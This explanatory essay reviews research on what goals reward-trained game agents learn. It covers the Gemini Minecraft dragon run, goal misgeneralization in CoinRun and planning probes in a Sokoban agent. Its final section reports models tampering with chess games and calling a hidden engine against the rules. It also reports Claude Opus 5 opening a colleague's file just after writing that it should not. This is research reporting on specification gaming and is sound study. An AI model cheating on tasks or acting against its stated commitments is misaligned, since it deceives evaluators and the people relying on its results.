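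Gemini had learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training text before the run began. This knowledge replaced the game reward in several ways, first by supplying the sequence of steps. DreamerV3's developers had to attach a reward to each item on the way to a diamond, but a language model can work out from what it has read that the portal requires Eyes of Ender and that the eyes require materials from the Nether. It can then check its inventory to see whether it has completed a step.

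Pretraining also made the first attempts far better than random. A typical program ran for 33.5 seconds, during which VPT would have chosen about 670 actions. To find the stronghold, one agent threw two Eyes of Ender from different places, recorded the directions they flew, and calculated where the two lines crossed. The calculated point was 43 meters from the portal room. Random play would never produce such a program, and agents could not learn it from a reward for killing the dragon until one of them had already won.

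Finally, the agents could learn from the details of their failures. Every unsuccessful attempt at the dragon would earn a reward of zero, but an error message or a report of what killed a player could give them an idea of what to change. After a flying monster's fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items, one agent wrote a rule for the team, and another added the cause and a remedy two minutes later. A reinforcement learning algorithm would usually need many such losses to change its policy reliably. The agents also reused their solutions, and one fix for a crafting problem appears in 655 programs.

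But the agents didn't always use what the model probably knew. They reached the End after about 13 hours, and the dragon killed them 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one of them finally pointed out that the crystals were healing the dragon and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. The team then took four hours and forty minutes to destroy all ten crystals, and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

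The game also preserved much of their progress. When a player died, the portals, bridges and chests of supplies remained, and teammates could sometimes recover what the player had dropped. After one agent drowned with all twelve Eyes of Ender, another collected them two and a half minutes before they would have disappeared. As with Go-Explore's archive, a failure did not send the team back to the beginning, whereas a death in DreamerV3's training did.

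### How far the dragon run can be generalized

Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, the first they tried. One success shows that the setup can work, but not how often it does. The run used Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player.

The agents also avoided much of what made Minecraft hard for VPT, which had only the screen, keyboard and mouse. Mineflayer gave them the exact blocks and creatures nearby, even behind solid rock, and the dragon's internal state. A plugin planned routes around obstacles. The 27 hours are therefore not directly comparable to the years of play in VPT's training, especially since they leave out the text and computing power used to train Gemini.

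According to the same paper, two community projects had already reported killing the dragon. In September 2026, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 did so on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level tools for the game. Another project combined a planner with a model that chose actions, but it played on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most monsters, and in a world already known from speedruns. The Gemini team claims only the first complete run in an unscouted world with the standard library and no other game-specific tools written by people. Mineflayer and its route planner are also human-made tools.

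The agents also had access to web search. None of their game programs used the web, and there is no mention of a search in their messages or in the report of a fifth agent that observed the run. Outside help during the run is therefore unlikely, but these checks don't cover everything an agent could have done with its other tools.

The researchers acknowledge that the run does not show whether the agents could master an unfamiliar game. A useful comparison would be a game with new rules and recipes that the agents could learn only by playing. If they still made progress, general skill at programming and finding mistakes would explain much of their success in Minecraft. If they failed, what people had already written about Minecraft would be the more important prior help.

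## What can be said about the goals of these agents

A record of wins does not show what goals an agent has, and researchers disagree about how reward shapes an agent. Some think all of an intelligent agent's abilities come from maximizing reward. Others argue that reward only strengthens certain computations in the network, and that the trained agent doesn't necessarily seek reward.

### Reward as the source of abilities

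Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that maximizing a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence. Their argument has four steps:

1. A reward can represent a wide variety of goals, such as winning at Go or keeping a kitchen clean.
2. In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to collect a lot of reward. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other animals about the hiding places.
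3. An agent that maximizes reward well in such an environment must therefore have these abilities, even if nobody gave it a separate objective for each.
4. Agents can learn by trial and error to maximize reward well. The researchers present this step as a conjecture.

The main example is AlphaZero. It learned from game results alone to play new openings, balance influence and territory, and play safely when ahead. Earlier Go researchers had treated such skills as separate problems.

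TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says its supporters offer no specific evidence. Other critics dispute the first step. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against preferring a single number to methods that keep several objectives separate. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action.

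Suppose, for example, that an agent passes through two rooms and must choose the same door, left or right, in both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for going left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. Left-left and right-right should both earn the maximum, M, so L₁ + L₂ = R₁ + R₂ = M, and the four rewards add up to 2M. But the two wrong combinations, L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, also add up to 2M, so they cannot both earn less than M. For both to earn less, the reward in the second room would have to depend on the agent's choice in the first.

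Winning a board game is easy to express as a reward, so these objections matter little for AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues make a qualification that matters more for Minecraft. They write that an agent cannot learn from long or endless streams of experience without intermediate feedback, so their hypothesis does not imply that rewarding only the final diamond would be enough.

The hypothesis is also more about abilities than goals. The researchers expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, so an agent's skill is poor evidence of which reward produced it. A Dota 2 agent needs to fight, coordinate and plan whether it is trying to win or to collect gold.

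### Reward as a reinforcer

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, asks whether trained agents seek reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such an agent. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods without a world model, such as PPO. His argument runs as follows:

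1. Reward affects the network only by changing its weights. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the change is α · A · ∇ log π(a | s), where α is the step size, A is the action's advantage, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward enters only through A.
2. These changes build on what the network already computes. When a robot earns a reward for putting trash in a bin, its network is probably processing information about the trash, not about the reward.
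3. Training therefore strengthens computations that lead to putting trash away. It would strengthen reward-seeking only if the network were already choosing actions because it expected a reward.
4. Selecting agents for high reward also selects for whatever always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects does just as well.
5. Some theorems guarantee that learning ends with a policy that maximizes reward, but they require far more exploration than a real agent can do.

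Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for reproductive success but did not produce people who pursue it above everything else. He accepts that some agents may come to value reward, but he doesn't expect it to be their main goal.

In a reply, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favor agents that aim for reward. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an agent whose rewards are assigned by people, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what they will rate most highly. Steve Byrnes preferred the weaker claim that agents won't *necessarily* maximize reward. If reward and success coincide early in training, an agent may come to want either or both.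 An agent that wants success might avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward.

Whether an agent optimizes reward also depends on its algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question about the essay, cites gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. AlphaZero and MuZero support this view because their search explicitly looks for moves with the best predicted result. OpenAI Five has no such search. After training, rewards no longer affected its network, and it could play without anyone calculating them. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states from success metrics and points out that a trained agent only continues to choose actions. For a finished agent like OpenAI Five, the useful question is therefore which outcomes it learned to bring about.

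Two explanations fit VPT's crafting-table glitch, in which the agent triggered the reward without getting a usable table. The agent may have been optimizing for reward, but Turner's account also predicts the glitch, because the reward strengthened the actions that triggered it. To distinguish between these explanations, a test would also need to offer the agent a usable table that earned no reward.

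### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, then moved the coin to random places.

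The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favor getting the coin over going right.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, measured how often this happens. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that did not aim for it. The difference could be because the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a success rate of almost 60% might have suggested that the agent was looking for the coin.

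Varying the coin's position during training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin at different places in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the value function used in training. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

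Two other experiments used mazes. An agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Keys had been scarce in training, so collecting as many as possible had been a good way to earn rewards.

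Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Let τ be the path that an agent takes. They compare

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)  with  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The calculation compares two probabilities: that of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R, and that of the path if the agent is following some fixed rule d for reacting to what is in front of it. The weights η represent how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. In a simple grid world, paths to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with only 0.07 for paths in which the agent got lost from a new starting point. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it could not easily settle whether VPT follows a goal or a routine.

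### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Behavior alone often can't show whether an agent has a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans inside an agent's neural network and changed them. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent updates its memory three times before each move, but its developers gave it no world model or search algorithm.

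The researchers trained simple probes on the network's activity for each square. One probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of this information itself.

Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as they would if the agent were using the time to improve its plan.

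To test whether the plans guided the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then changed the activity g for certain squares:

g′ = g + w

Here w is the direction that a probe associates with a prediction, such as "the agent will never step here". The researchers added this prediction along the short route and pointed the agent towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, out of 200 levels of each type. For comparison, they also used directions from untrained, random probes.

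| Network layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore influence what the agent does. But the researchers changed only the route, and the agent still put every box on a target. To find out how the network represents the goal itself, they could try to make the network treat an ordinary square as a target and see whether the agent pushed a box there.

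### Three tests for pursuing a win

These experiments suggest three tests of whether an agent pursues winning:

- **Sacrifice:** The agent gives up rewarded intermediate events when this makes a win more likely. The test is informative only if giving them up lowers the agent's total reward, because otherwise a reward collector would do the same.
- **Missing cues:** The agent still pursues the win when the things that usually accompany it are missing or point elsewhere. The CoinRun agent failed a test of this kind.
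- **Intervention:** Changing the network's internal representation of the outcome changes the agent's behavior to match. The Sokoban agent passed a similar test for its routes.

An agent can also fail through lack of skill, so a failure suggests a different goal only if the agent competently pursues something else.

**AlphaZero and related programs.** AlphaZero received no reward for intermediate events, so the sacrifice test does not apply directly, although AlphaGo's half-point wins come close to passing it. KataGo's losses to ring attacks look like failures of the missing-cues test, but they probably came from a lack of skill. The full programs are designed so that changing their value estimates changes their moves. Jenner and colleagues worked on Leela's network alone and changed information about future moves, but not a representation of winning.

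**OpenAI Five.** Giving up gold for position does not count as a sacrifice, because it probably increased the agent's total reward. Neither Raiman et al. nor Berner et al. report a test of true sacrifice or a missing-cues test, and both groups read the agent's memory without changing it.

**AlphaStar.** In a sacrifice test, researchers could give AlphaStar a human plan that was certain to lose and see whether it abandoned the plan. Vinyals and colleagues do not report running this test or intervening on how the network represents winning. Exploiter agents used unfamiliar attacks against the main agents, but this tested the main agents' defenses rather than their goals.

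**VPT.** Jucys and colleagues came closest to a sacrifice test when they gave the agent a choice between a tree and diamond ore, but the result was inconclusive. Their villager experiment was a kind of missing-cues test, though the agent's mistake was probably perceptual. They did not change any representation of a diamond.

**DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4.** Hafner and colleagues report none of these tests for either agent. A sacrifice test for DreamerV3 could include a diamond that the agent can reach in time only by skipping several easier milestones. A test for Dreamer 4 would have to show that the agent pursues a diamond even when it is prompted for something else.

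### Agents told to win in words

A language model can receive its objective as an instruction. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, reported that some reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering) tampered with the game when asked to beat a chess engine. AlphaZero could not have won this way, because it could choose only legal moves and the rules decided the result. A model with access to the computer running the game can take many other actions.

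The finding shows that asking a model to win does not tell it which methods are acceptable. It doesn't show that the models cared more about winning than about obeying the rules, because they may have thought any method was allowed.

Later evidence suggests that the prompt's wording strongly affects how often agents cheat. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated a different chess test by Valentine, in which the prompt asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". They had criticized the original test for leaving it unclear whether agents could use a chess engine. When they instead asked agents to demonstrate "chess ability with other players", cheating fell sharply.

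In one board-game test, agents start from a favorable position in chess or Go and play against another model. They can find the address of a game engine in a configuration file, and they cheat if they call that engine for help. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-6 Astra cheated in 25% of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82% and Grok 4.7 in all of them. The agents received much the same objective, so these large differences must come mainly from the models and the software that runs them.

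Ambiguity does not explain all the cheating. Across the benchmark, adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to submit one's own work often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. An agent's statements also do not reliably predict what it will do. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next action.

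*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models exploited flaws in a task, and that more reasoning effort raised the rate further. Without access to the companies' training environments, the researchers could not tell whether training had directly rewarded such exploits or had taught a style of reasoning that makes models more likely to find them.
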